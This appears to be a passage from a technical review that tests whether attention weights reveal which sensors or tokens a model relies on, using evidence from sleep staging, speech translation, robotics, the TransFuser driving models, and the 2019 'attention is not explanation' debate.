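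Leaving out EEG lowers macro F1 by at most 0.022, even though EEG receives more than half of the attention in every stage except REM. The other sensors, mainly EOG, must carry much of the same information about sleep stage. The system was also trained on random subsets of the sensors, so it is well prepared for missing ones. This test therefore measures how well the remaining sensors can replace EEG, while the attention weights describe what the system does when EEG is present.

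Another comparison suggests that the task only loosely determines the weights. The researchers replaced the learned weights with a plain average of the streams and tested the result on six external datasets. Macro F1 fell by 0.010 to 0.030 on three datasets and by no more than 0.002 on the others. The earlier layers could still learn to produce weaker vectors for less useful streams, so a plain average doesn't guarantee that every stream has equal influence. But if a network with equal weights stages sleep almost as well, the learned weights can't be essential to its predictions.

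### Weights and signal quality

Attention might still help detect when a sensor fails. To test this, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues divided each simulated recording into 48 windows and added bursts of interference that lasted six windows on average and affected up to half of the recording. The training data contained the same kind of interference, so the model could learn to discount it.

The average weights ranged from 0.214 to 0.312, but the differences did not identify the corrupted sensors. In one experiment, the same bursts of interference affected the heart and brain sensors together. If attention followed signal quality, people with more interference should have had lower weights on both sensors, but the correlation between the corrupted fraction and the weight was close to zero (between −0.08 and +0.02 for the heart sensor and between +0.03 and +0.06 for the brain sensor).

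The researchers then built a version with a quality gate, a learned factor that scales each sensor's contribution to the linear path. They tested it on simulated people whose sensors each had a 35% chance of being three times as noisy as normal. The gate received a slightly noisy indicator of whether the sensor was degraded. The gate's rank correlation with the sensor's true condition was 0.78, compared with 0.24 for the attention weight. The highest possible correlation for a continuous score was about 0.83, because each sensor was either degraded or not.

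Gating raised AUC from 0.783 to 0.828, and gated logistic regression without attention reached 0.845. The comparison is uneven because the attention layer doesn't receive the indicator. The result shows that a model can use information about quality when that information is provided, but that attention recovers only a little of it from the features alone.

In a simulation that combined unreliable sensors with the interaction between heart and brain, the gate's correlation with the sensors' condition fell to between 0.11 and 0.15, while attention's was between 0.17 and 0.26. Training adjusts the gate only through the linear path, which can't use the interaction. A learned gate can therefore also be a poor indicator of sensor quality when it is on the wrong path.

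*NAPS* reports a much more encouraging result for attention. The researchers made selected channels uninformative for 100 consecutive 30-second windows, or 50 minutes, and plotted the change in the weights. They describe three cases:

- When they corrupted four EEG channels, attention to those channels dropped and moved mainly to the intact EEG channels, with a smaller increase for the other modalities.
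- When they corrupted all the EOG channels, attention moved to both EEG and EMG, with more going to the stronger signal.
- In a recording analysed without any EEG, they corrupted two EOG channels, and attention moved to the remaining EOG channels.

The movement within a modality suggests that the fusion layer responds to the state of individual channels and hasn't just learned a fixed preference for EEG. BioSync's weights did not show this movement. But the researchers simulated corruption by overwriting the outputs of the pretrained networks with uninformative distributions, not by adding noise to the electrical signals, so the fusion layer received input that gave no support to any particular sleep stage. A loose electrode might instead cause a pretrained network to make a confident wrong prediction, which would be harder to detect.

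The evidence is also qualitative: heat maps of example recordings, with no count of how often attention moved correctly and no comparison with the change in the predictions. Corrupting one channel in each of the 424 recordings and correlating the amount of corruption with the change in that channel's attention weight would give a figure to compare with BioSync's.

### Weights and saliency within one signal

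*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and more precise comparison, although it concerns moments in a single audio signal rather than different sensors. The models have an encoder, which produces one vector for every 40 milliseconds of audio, and a decoder, which writes the text piece by piece. For each piece, cross-attention gives every moment of the recording a weight.

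The independent measure is a saliency map, which scores each part of the input by its effect on the output. To compute it, the researchers divided the spectrogram (the strength of each sound frequency over time) into small regions, masked a random half of them, and measured how much the predicted probabilities for the next piece of text shifted. They repeated this 20,000 times, then reduced the map to one score per moment and correlated those scores with the attention weights. Making these maps for their smallest model took about 27 hours on one graphics processor, while transcribing the same test set and saving the attention weights took two and a half minutes. That speed is much of the reason attention is appealing as a measure.

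Individual heads were unreliable indicators of saliency. In the smallest model, which has six decoder layers with eight heads each, their correlations with saliency ranged from −0.02 to 0.52. Averaging the heads within a layer was considerably more reliable.

| Attention weights from the smallest model | Correlation with input saliency |
|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.521 |
| First layer, average of eight heads | 0.111 |
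| Last layer, average of eight heads | 0.588 |
| Average of all layers and heads | 0.577 |

Individual heads in the last layer correlate with saliency at 0.32 to 0.52, with a mean of 0.41. The average of the heads' maps correlates more strongly than any single head if the heads capture different parts of the relevant signal or if their errors partly cancel. If eight equally variable heads each correlated 0.41 with saliency and 0.42 with one another, their averaged map would correlate with saliency at about 0.59, close to the observed value.

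The late layers did best here, but in Abnar and Zuidema's verb model, raw weights from the last layer were much worse than those from the first. These results are compatible because every layer of a speech decoder attends to the same encoder outputs, so a late layer's weights refer to the same moments of speech as an early layer's.

In two larger models that transcribe and translate English and Italian, averaging over all layers also worked almost as well as using the best single layer, which was never more than 0.006 better. The correlations were 0.62 to 0.63 for English transcription and as low as 0.49 for translation from Italian to English. This is the most favourable evidence in the four studies for using averaged maps.

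Part of the remaining mismatch comes from the encoder, which mixes information from different moments before the decoder attends to its outputs. Papi and colleagues estimated how much by repeating the test with encoder outputs masked instead of parts of the spectrogram. The correlation for the smallest model rose from 0.58 to 0.75, and the increase across models ranged from 0.03 to 0.18. Attention is a better guide to which encoder outputs the decoder uses than to which sounds matter, but still an imperfect one.

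The "half" in the paper's title comes from reading correlations as percentages. The paper states that attention accounts for 49% to 63% of input relevance and 52% to 75% of encoder-output relevance. Shared variance is usually measured by squaring the correlation, which gives about 24% to 40% for the input and 27% to 57% for the encoder outputs.

In a deletion test, the researchers removed the highest-ranked moments in steps of 5% and measured how quickly the transcription deteriorated, on a scale where 100 is the best possible ranking. Attention scored 41.2, and the saliency map with one score per moment scored 52.9. The full saliency map scored 91.3, but it can also pick out particular frequencies, which attention can't. Comparing attention's score with that of a random ranking would show how much of the 41.2 reflects information about relevance.

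Attention and saliency are likely to correlate less between sensors. Each word in a transcript is spoken at a particular moment, so both measures tend to move forward through the recording, which alone would produce some correlation. Sensors that record the same event at the same time offer no comparable order. Papi and colleagues also adjusted the attention weights to reduce the influence of moments that attract weight regardless of the word. They averaged over heads and layers but kept every word and moment separate. A modality-by-modality table also averages over tokens and recordings, which their experiment doesn't test.

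### Changing the weights during training

Shikada and colleagues used attention to control training, as well as reading it. Their two-armed robot learns from human demonstrations to do tasks such as unplugging a cable or folding a towel. It receives language instructions, images from three cameras and measurements of the electric currents in its motors. The researchers calculate each input's share of attention and call it the robot's "dependence" on that input.

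During much of training, Targeted Modality Dropout finds the input with the largest attention share and deletes it from up to 60% of the examples in the next batch. It also adds an entropy term to the training objective that rewards equal shares. Under ordinary training, attention concentrated on vision. With this method, the final shares were 0.29 for language, 0.37 for vision and 0.34 for motor currents.

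The researchers then tested the robot on six tasks, with five trials of each. In the vision-loss condition, the robot had a 10% chance of losing all camera input each time it planned its next sequence of movements.

| | Successes with full vision | Successes with intermittent vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropout with entropy term | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
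| Random dropout without entropy term | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

The difference between 2 and 15 successes is too large to plausibly be chance, so the training method probably makes the robot more robust. The results for single tasks are less reliable. On the unplugging task, the new method succeeded in three of five trials with full vision and all five with intermittent vision, though losing the cameras is very unlikely to have helped. The total stayed at 15 because towel folding and trash disposal each had one fewer success.

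The method gave the robot direct practice at working without its cameras. Vision was the target in 51% of the steps in which dropout was active, so at the peak about 30% of training examples had no camera input. That practice could have made the robot robust even if the attention shares didn't correctly measure how much it depended on vision.

The random-dropout control might have separated these explanations, but it also lacks the entropy term, so it differs from the main method in two ways. It performed so badly with full vision that the researchers didn't test it without vision. The two explanations predict opposite results for that test. At the end of training, the control gave 0.95 of its attention to vision, so if attention measures reliance, losing vision should have hurt its performance badly. If practice is what matters, it should have performed fairly well, because at the peak about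 20% of its training examples also lacked vision.

The entropy term had already brought the attention shares to 0.29, 0.37 and 0.34 before any dropout began, and the shares were the same at the end of training. This term directly rewards equal attention, and a network can earn that reward by changing its attention weights without changing how much its actions depend on each input. If the shares were enough to explain robustness, a robot trained with the entropy term alone should be as robust as one trained with the complete method. Training such a robot for the full period would test this.

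The labels on the inputs are also unreliable. Shikada and colleagues acknowledge that another part of the network mixes the language and vision tokens before they reach the attention layers that provide the shares. Some of the 0.29 that goes to "language" may therefore be attention to visual information.

One measurement comes close to testing reliance. Shikada and colleagues compared how abruptly the robot's commands changed when it switched to a plan made without camera input and when it switched to one made with it. After ordinary training, the change was 3.12 times as large without camera input as with it, and after the new method the ratio was 2.29. The robot's output became less sensitive to losing vision, as the attention shares would suggest. But two training methods are too few to show whether the shares predict the size of the effect, and practice without vision would also reduce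 this sensitivity. They write that they haven't demonstrated a causal link between the corrected shares and the robustness.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compare attention with different things. The best evidence for attention in *NAPS* concerns signal quality. When its attention weights are compared with the effect of removing a sensor, as in the BioSync experiment, they match in overall order but not in size, and the result for REM sleep is uncertain. The speech study has higher correlations, but they are for moments within one signal, where the timing of the words helps.

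Whether information has to pass through attention also matters. BioSync's weights began to agree with removal effects when the outcome required the attention path, and the sleep system sends everything to its classifier through the weighted average. Mixing weakens the connection between attention and reliance by changing what the tokens contain before they are weighted. Of the four studies, only the speech study measures this effect.

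The attention layers also differ in how easily they can detect a bad signal. In the version of the sleep system that combines predictions, the fusion layer takes the outputs of trained classifiers, which may show how uncertain each classifier is. BioSync computes its keys directly from standardized features, where extra noise is as likely to raise an attention score as to lower it. The sleep system also uses additive attention, the type that agreed best with mutual information in Wen and colleagues' text models, while the other three systems use dot products.

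BioSync's nearly uniform weights may partly reflect its small size and limited training. It learned from a few hundred simulated people, while the sleep system's fusion module learned from 9,885 overnight recordings. But when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues changed a setting to exaggerate differences between attention scores, the weights varied about four times as much from person to person, and AUC barely moved, from 0.874 to 0.872. In that model, very different attention patterns can produce the same accuracy, so training for accuracy does little to make the weights informative.

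No study has varied these factors one at a time. The easiest place to start would be the version of BioSync without a linear bypass path, which the researchers have already trained. It reached an AUC of 0.911 on their original simulated data, compared with 0.928 for the full model. Removing each sensor from that version would show whether its attention weights predict how much it relies on each one.

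## Does attention to a sensor's tokens mean that its signal is used?

Because of how transformers work, a sensor's tokens can receive most of the attention while its signal barely affects the output, and a sensor can be essential even if its tokens receive almost no attention. TransFuser, which drives a simulated car using camera images and LiDAR scans, is a useful case because its developers published detailed attention counts and also trained a version without LiDAR input.

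### Tokens that hold another sensor's information

After the first attention layer, a token labeled with one sensor also contains information from the others. Suppose a LiDAR token's content is now 30% LiDAR and 70% camera. An image token that still holds only camera information attends to the LiDAR token with a weight of 0.9 and to itself with a weight of 0.1. The map shows 90% of the attention going to LiDAR, but only 27% (0.9 × 0.3) of what the image token receives comes from the LiDAR scan.

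TransFuser mixes its tokens heavily. Two convolutional networks process the images and the LiDAR scan side by side. At four stages, a transformer takes tokens from both networks, applies four attention layers and adds its output to the features in both. By the fourth stage, the "LiDAR" tokens may already contain camera information from the three earlier stages. Even at the first stage, the tokens have passed through three attention layers before reaching the last one, where the counts in *TransFuser* are taken. Attention rollout can't simply trace the weights back to the sensors, because the convolutions between stages also combine neighbouring tokens, which the attention weights don't reflect.

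Mixing can also hide a sensor that the model does use. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts sound and video, on multiple-choice questions about people speaking in videos. In most layers, the position that produces the answer attends mainly to text. The researchers blocked selected attention connections in seven neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell.

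Blocking attention from the answer position directly to the sound and video made little difference to the probability. Blocking attention from the question's tokens to the sound and video in the middle layers lowered it, as did blocking attention from the answer position to the question in the late layers. Audio and video information therefore reaches the question's tokens first, then passes from them to the answer position. The model used both modalities for questions about what someone said, but mainly video for questions about visible events.

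A map of the answer position would show all of this as attention to text. In the omnimodal models where Mukherjee and colleagues found that text received up to 95% of the attention, some of that attention may likewise have collected information about sounds and images from text tokens that already contained it.

### Long and short value vectors

A token's contribution to the output of an attention head is its weight multiplied by its transformed value vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write this as αf(x), where α is the attention weight and

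f(x) = (xW_V + b_V) W_O.

Here x is the token's vector, W_V and b_V produce its value vector, and W_O is the matrix that the head applies afterwards. They propose measuring the length of αf(x) instead of α alone. Suppose an ECG token has an attention weight of 0.8 and a transformed value of length 0.1, while an EEG token has a weight of 0.2 and a transformed value of length 2. The ECG token contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the EEG token contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the EEG contribution is five times as large even though the ECG cell is four times as bright on the map.

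Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT, a text model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 extracts from Wikipedia. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths averaged 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

The mismatch was greatest for the separator token, which marks the end of a paragraph. It received very large weights, but its vectors tended to be shorter where its weights were larger (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so weight and length didn't systematically cancel. BERT also gave frequent words shorter vectors but not smaller weights, so a map of the weights wouldn't show that BERT discounts these words. In a translation model, using both weights and lengths matched German words to their English equivalents more accurately than using weights alone.

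A network could discount a useless sensor in the same way without changing the sensor's share of attention. This might explain how BioSync could give a quarter of its attention to speech features that were pure noise. Nobody has published the lengths of BioSync's value vectors, but anyone with the trained model could compute them in a few minutes.

*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) calls interpretations that ignore these lengths inaccurate. But the lengths alone don't show that a signal is used. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions can cancel when the head adds them up, and later layers may not use the direction a contribution points in. A long contribution can also be constant. If a sensor's value vector is (3, 0) in every recording, it shifts the output by the same amount for a given attention weight, whatever the sensor measured. Reliance on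 a signal depends on how much the contribution changes when the signal changes.

### Tokens that absorb attention

Researchers call a token like BERT's separator an attention sink because it receives a disproportionate share of the attention and contributes little. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token receives the largest weight in 98% of attention heads, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A common explanation is that each row of softmax weights has to add up to 1, even when nothing in the input is useful to the query. Putting the weight on a token with a tiny value vector adds almost nothing to the output. Suppose a sink has a value of length 0.01 and takes 0.95 of the weight, while all the other values have length 1. The head's output then has a length of at most 0.06, so the head has little effect.

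Sinks that lie among one sensor's tokens inflate that sensor's share in a modality-by-modality table. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found such sinks in models that answer questions about images. Certain patches, mostly in the background, attracted large weights from every word. In one picture, the words "knife" and "cup" attended to the same irrelevant patches. The tokens for these patches had extreme values in the same few components as the first text token, so the researchers could identify sinks without using the attention weights.

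Blocking the text's attention to the visual sinks hardly changed performance, but blocking its attention to the same number of randomly chosen image tokens lowered performance significantly. Without this random control, the first result could be explained by the model having more image tokens than it needed. The sinks' contributions, measured as attention weight times transformed value, were also well below those of other image tokens.

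Some of these tokens hold almost no information about the picture. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the tokens that become sinks in the language model have a similarity above 0.95 across different images, even before the model's first layer. Attention to tokens that are nearly the same for every input can't reveal much about any one input. The layer also matters. *SAGE* (2026) shows that some visual sinks stay in place whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers depends on the prompt.

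Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that attention to video tokens, measured at the position that produces the answer, jumped at layer 31 and stayed high to the end of the network. Most of the jump came from a few tokens, generally the first patch of each frame, which had the characteristics of sinks. Accuracy stayed at 42.24% when the researchers blocked this attention from layer 31 onwards, and was 42.52% when they stopped all text tokens from attending to either video or audio in those layers. The video tokens therefore no longer affect accuracy in the layers where the map suggests the model relies on them most. The model does use the video, but it transfers that information in earlier layers, through the question.

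Not all researchers agree that sinks are inert. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the first-token sink encodes structured, global information that shapes the model's output. Kang and colleagues' own results show that the weight on sinks can affect the output even when their content doesn't. In one test they moved 60% of the sinks' attention, including that of text sinks, to other image tokens. When they did this in every head, the model stopped producing usable answers and scored zero on three benchmarks. Doing it only in heads that focus on the image slightly improved the scores. A large weight on a sink limits how much a head takes in from other tokens, and many heads evidently need that limit.

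All of these sinks are in text models or models built on them. Small networks for body sensors use the same softmax, but whether they develop sinks is an open question. In the sleep-staging map of Fang and colleagues, almost every row had its weight in the same few columns, a pattern that sinks would also produce. EEG and EOG predict sleep stages well on their own, so those columns probably hold useful information too. Blocking the brightest columns, and then an equal number of random columns from the same two sensors, would show how much useful information the brightest ones hold.

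### Routes that bypass attention

Information can also reach the output without passing through the attention weights, as it does through residual connections and BioSync's linear path. After its last stage, TransFuser also averages the features of each branch, reduces them to 512 numbers per branch, and adds the two sets. A small network predicts the car's path from the sum, so LiDAR information would reach the prediction even if every attention weight between the two sensors were zero.

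The developers trained a model that has only this route, called Late Fusion, with no transformers between the branches. They tested it on Longest6, a benchmark of 36 simulated routes. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for collisions and other infractions. Late Fusion scored 33.3, 40.6 and 37.5 in three training runs, against 49.5, 51.6 and 56.7 for TransFuser. Attention clearly improves the driving, but Late Fusion still receives LiDAR scans and can use them, even though its cross-modal attention map would be empty.

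They also removed attention's output in one direction at a time. The score was 48.0 when only camera information could enter the other branch and 46.4 when only LiDAR information could. Both are slightly below the worst run of the full model, but each version was trained only once, so the differences could be partly chance. Removing all attention-based transfer in one direction seems to lower the score by only a few points, perhaps because the final sum still combines the two branches.

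The last way LiDAR affects the car's behaviour is outside the network. A safety rule overrides the car's movement if the LiDAR detects anything in a small rectangle in front of the car. No analysis of the network's attention could detect this direct dependence on LiDAR.

### What TransFuser's attention counts show

*Multi-Modal Fusion Transformer for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reports attention counts from 1,000 frames of road junctions in one simulated town. The five most-attended tokens all came from the other sensor for 62.75% of image tokens and 78.45% of LiDAR tokens, far above the 2.9% expected by chance. These counts show that the model tends to attend across the two sensor branches, and the paper concludes that it combines the sensors effectively. However, a "LiDAR" token may already hold a good deal of camera information by the time attention is measured, and the counts don't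 account for the lengths of the value vectors.

*TransFuser* reports separate figures for each head at each stage, using the looser rule that at least one of the five must come from the other sensor. The table lists these percentages, rounded to one decimal place, alongside the chance levels for this version's 110 image tokens and 64 LiDAR tokens.

| Query tokens | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Random draw |
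|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, image | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.2 |
| Stage 1, LiDAR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 99.4 |
| Stage 2, image | 99.8 | 100.0 | 39.7 | 100.0 | 90.2 |
| Stage 2, LiDAR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 99.4 |
| Stage 3, image | 44.6 | 7.6 | 27.7 | 100.0 | 90.2 |
| Stage 3, LiDAR | 98.7 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Stage 4, image | 77.8 | 80.1 | 90.1 | 80.1 | 90.2 |
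| Stage 4, LiDAR | 90.0 | 95.9 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.4 |

The paper describes cross-attention in the fourth stage as extensive and takes this as a sign that the model combines the sensors effectively. But overall, the table shows no more cross-attention than it would if the heads chose tokens at random. The figures for image tokens, 78% to 90%, are all slightly below chance. Two of the four figures for LiDAR tokens are also below chance, and the other two exceed it by less than a percentage point.

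The early stages depart from chance far more. At the first stage, LiDAR tokens almost never have an image token among the five tokens they attend to most, while image tokens almost always have a LiDAR token among theirs. Attention from both sensors leans towards LiDAR, but this could be due to attention sinks rather than early reliance on LiDAR. Parts of a LiDAR grid are often empty, and tokens for empty areas would resemble one another and hold little information, like the background patches that become sinks in image models. Checking this explanation would require the value lengths and the positions of the most-attended tokens.

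### Driving without the LiDAR input

Latent TransFuser has the same two-branch architecture as TransFuser, with 64 tokens in the second branch. That branch receives a fixed grid of coordinates instead of the LiDAR scan, with one channel for left to right and one for front to back, each from −1 to 1. The network still has to predict a road map and the positions of other vehicles from this branch. Apart from a marker for the car's next goal, any change in these tokens from one scene to the next must come from the camera.

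An attention map of Latent TransFuser could therefore have a bright column where the LiDAR column normally is, even though no LiDAR data enters the network. If the counts for this model resembled those in the table, the table's counts would provide little evidence about whether the original TransFuser uses its LiDAR data. The developers trained both models but report the counts only for TransFuser.

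On Longest6, three training runs of the camera-only Latent TransFuser had driving scores of 50.0, 50.5 and 49.7, compared with 49.5, 51.6 and 56.7 for TransFuser, which also takes LiDAR input. The averages differ by about 2.5 points, while scores from three tests of a single TransFuser model ranged from 44.2 to 59.5. On this evidence, the LiDAR input adds little or nothing. But the safety rule was active in all these runs and used a real LiDAR sensor for both models, so even the car driven by Latent TransFuser could stop for obstacles that its network had missed.

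The results differ in other set-ups. The next table includes versions that applied the rule only when the car was edging forward after a long stop, ensembles that combine the models from all three training runs, and scores from the official CARLA leaderboard, which uses 100 secret routes.

| | Longest6: no LiDAR input | Longest6: LiDAR input | Leaderboard: no LiDAR input | Leaderboard: LiDAR input |
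|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, rule always active | 50.0 | 49.5 | 47.1 | 41.9 |
| One model, rule limited | 42.2 | 42.5 | 42.4 | 50.6 |
| Ensemble, rule limited | 36.2 | 47.3 | 45.0 | 61.2 |

The apparent benefit of LiDAR ranges from −5 to +16 points. For the published leaderboard comparison, the developers replaced the LiDAR rule in Latent TransFuser with one based on the vehicles that its own network detects. Its ensemble scored 45.20, and TransFuser's scored 61.18. The developers suggest that combining models helps TransFuser more because its training runs differ more from one another. If so, part of the 16-point gap comes from combining models, since single models under the same limited rule differ by 8 points.

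Even a precise comparison of this kind would show only how well the camera can replace LiDAR, because Latent TransFuser learned to drive without LiDAR from the start. The trained TransFuser might still depend on LiDAR to locate other cars and crash without it, just as a model with two identical sensors might have learned to use only one of them. Equal scores after retraining are evidence that the sensors provide overlapping information for the driving task, but they don't show how either network uses its inputs.

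### Later comparisons

Tests on recorded traffic suggest even more overlap. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that scores a model's planned path against real scenes, on which human drivers score 94.8. Over three training runs, TransFuser scored 83.9 ± 0.4 and Latent TransFuser 83.5 ± 0.6. A model that received only the car's own motion and its goal scored 66.4, so the cameras raise the score substantially, while adding LiDAR barely changes it. *NAVSIM* suggests that this may be partly due to the scoring, which doesn't count some collisions from behind, where LiDAR could help but the front cameras can't.

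They also retrained TransFuser with a LiDAR range of 16 metres in each direction instead of 32. The score fell to 79.1, below that of the version with no LiDAR. So the second branch's input can affect the driving even when a normal LiDAR scan brings no measurable benefit. The shorter range also reduces the area in which the network has to predict vehicles and the road map during training, and the developers consider this a likely cause of the drop.

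On a harder version of the benchmark, *MindDrive* (2025) lists Latent TransFuser slightly ahead of TransFuser, at 62.3 against 60.5. These scores cover only the first of two stages. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced this version, uses 450 scenes in the first stage and another 5,462 in the second. A difference of 1.8 points without repeated training runs is no evidence that LiDAR hurts performance. *ManeuverFlow* (2026) still builds on both models, and in the camera-only one it replaces the LiDAR scan with a learned template that is the same for every scene.

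Simulating faults in a sensor while a trained model drives comes closer to measuring how much the model relies on that sensor. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested their own trained TransFuser this way on the Longest6 routes, with faults such as mud on the camera lens or a blocked section of the LiDAR scan.

| Damaged sensor | Driving score, mean and standard deviation over three runs |
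|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 ± 7.3 |
| LiDAR | 36.4 ± 6.8 |
| Both | 24.5 ± 7.0 |

When the camera was already damaged, damaging the LiDAR as well lowered the score by 7.6 points. This suggests that the model uses LiDAR, at least when the images are poor, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, given three runs with standard deviations of about 7. Tao and colleagues conclude that TransFuser relies more on the camera, because damaging the camera alone lowered the score more than damaging the LiDAR alone. The difference is only 4.3 points, and it also depends on how severe the simulated faults were for each sensor.

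They add that a damaged sensor goes on influencing the combined features "in proportion to its trained attention weight". This would be true if each token held information from only one sensor, all value vectors had the same length, and every signal had to pass through attention. TransFuser mixes its tokens at four stages and then adds the two branches directly, so its attention weights can't measure how much each sensor influences the combined features.

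## What did the debate over attention as explanation establish?

Researchers working on text models met this problem first. By 2019, many papers explained a prediction by colouring the words that received the most attention, much as sensor papers now colour modalities. Three papers that year tested whether the prediction depended on those words. Their interpretations differed much more than their results.

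### Rival rankings and shuffled weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested models that classify texts, answer questions about them, or judge whether one sentence follows from another. In each model, an encoder turned the words into vectors, and one attention layer averaged these into a single vector used for the prediction. Their main encoder was recurrent and processed the text in both directions, so each word's vector also reflected the words around it. For comparison, they used a feed-forward encoder that processed each word separately.

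If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace used two such measures, the gradient and leave-one-out. The gradient is how fast the output changes as a word's input changes, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out is how much deleting a word changes the output. They compared the ranking of words by attention weight with the ranking by each measure, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

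The table gives average values for six of the datasets, with a range where the two predicted classes differ.

| Dataset | Recurrent encoder, gradients | Feed-forward encoder, gradients | Recurrent encoder, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
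| Type of anemia in hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

Attention agreed weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores when the encoder was recurrent, and much more strongly when it was feed-forward. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder spreads information from each word to the others, so a weight on one word's vector also applies to information from other words. They acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a gold standard, and that many irrelevant words could add noise to τ. But noise should also have weakened the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which on average agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

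Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights directly. One model gave a negative film review a score of 0.01, with a large weight on the word "waste". Shuffling the weights among the words changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but change a classifier's output by at most 0.01. In the same review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" and still get 0.01. Such weights existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital notes that the model labelled as diabetic, where a few words were decisive and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

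### Does a second explanation refute the first?

Adversarial weights are easy to find because many different sets of attention weights give the same output. When a model gives one yes-or-no answer, each word's vector pushes the answer up or down by some amount, and the output depends only on the weighted average of these amounts. Reviews in one dataset average 179 words. For a review of that length, the weights must add up to 1 and keep this average the same, which leaves 177 independent ways to change them without changing the output.

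Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, make this point about flexibility and add two objections. First, the components that compute a network's attention weights are trained together with the rest of it, but Jain and Wallace substituted new weights by hand, one text at a time, and did not show that any trained model would produce them. Second, even if one did, another explanation wouldn't make the original one false.

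To meet the first objection, they trained whole models to imitate an ordinary model's predictions while making their attention weights as different from that model's as possible. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. They also tested whether the weights were useful outside the model by fixing them in a simpler network that processes each word separately. The other figures in the table are F1 scores.

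| | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Same model, uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Trained adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Adversary's distance from ordinary attention | 0.646 | 0.576 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| Simple network with ordinary weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
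| Simple network with uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network with adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three datasets, the adversary performed about as well as the ordinary model while using very different attention. It did worse on the diabetes notes, but a milder adversary matched the ordinary model's 0.775 at a distance of 0.409. So trained models can make nearly the same predictions with quite different maps, as Jain and Wallace had suspected. However, Wiegreffe and Pinter found the effect smaller than it had appeared in the text-by-text search.

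The simple network also did better with the ordinary weights than with the adversary's on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something meaningful about the words. That seems right, but a weight that helps a second network shows only that the word is informative about the label. The first network may not have relied on that word.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test may be their most useful. Before interpreting attention, they replaced it with uniform weights, and on two news datasets F1 fell by less than 0.01. They dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One was the hockey and baseball set, on which Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations, so those correlations provide little evidence about models that need attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter still found the correlation tests as a whole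 convincing.

### Erasing the most-attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test that ignored the encoder and asked only whether the weights reflect the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer. They set a chosen weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. One of their designs attends to sentences instead of words. The texts averaged between 4 and 16 sentences, which is about as close as a text model gets to a table with a handful of sensors.

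Erasing the most-attended sentence changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. Erasing a random sentence changed it in about 2% to 5%, so the weights did carry some information. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread over a text. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to identify the topic. Overlapping sensors could produce the same result, because when a sleep model loses its EEG, much the same evidence may remain in the EOG. An unchanged decision therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the erased item.

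Redundancy is only part of the explanation, though. Serrano and Smith also erased items from the top of a ranking downwards until the model's decision changed. They did this with a ranking by attention and a ranking by gradient, using the same redundant texts for both. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures for more than half of the texts. In models without an encoder, the attention ranking generally did as well as the gradient ranking or better.

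Later accounts sometimes overstate this evidence against attention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that removing low-attention words sometimes caused catastrophic failures. In Serrano and Smith's tests of single items, a random item rarely had more effect than the most-attended one, and when it did, the two items' attention weights were usually close. Serrano and Smith describe attention as a noisy predictor of importance.

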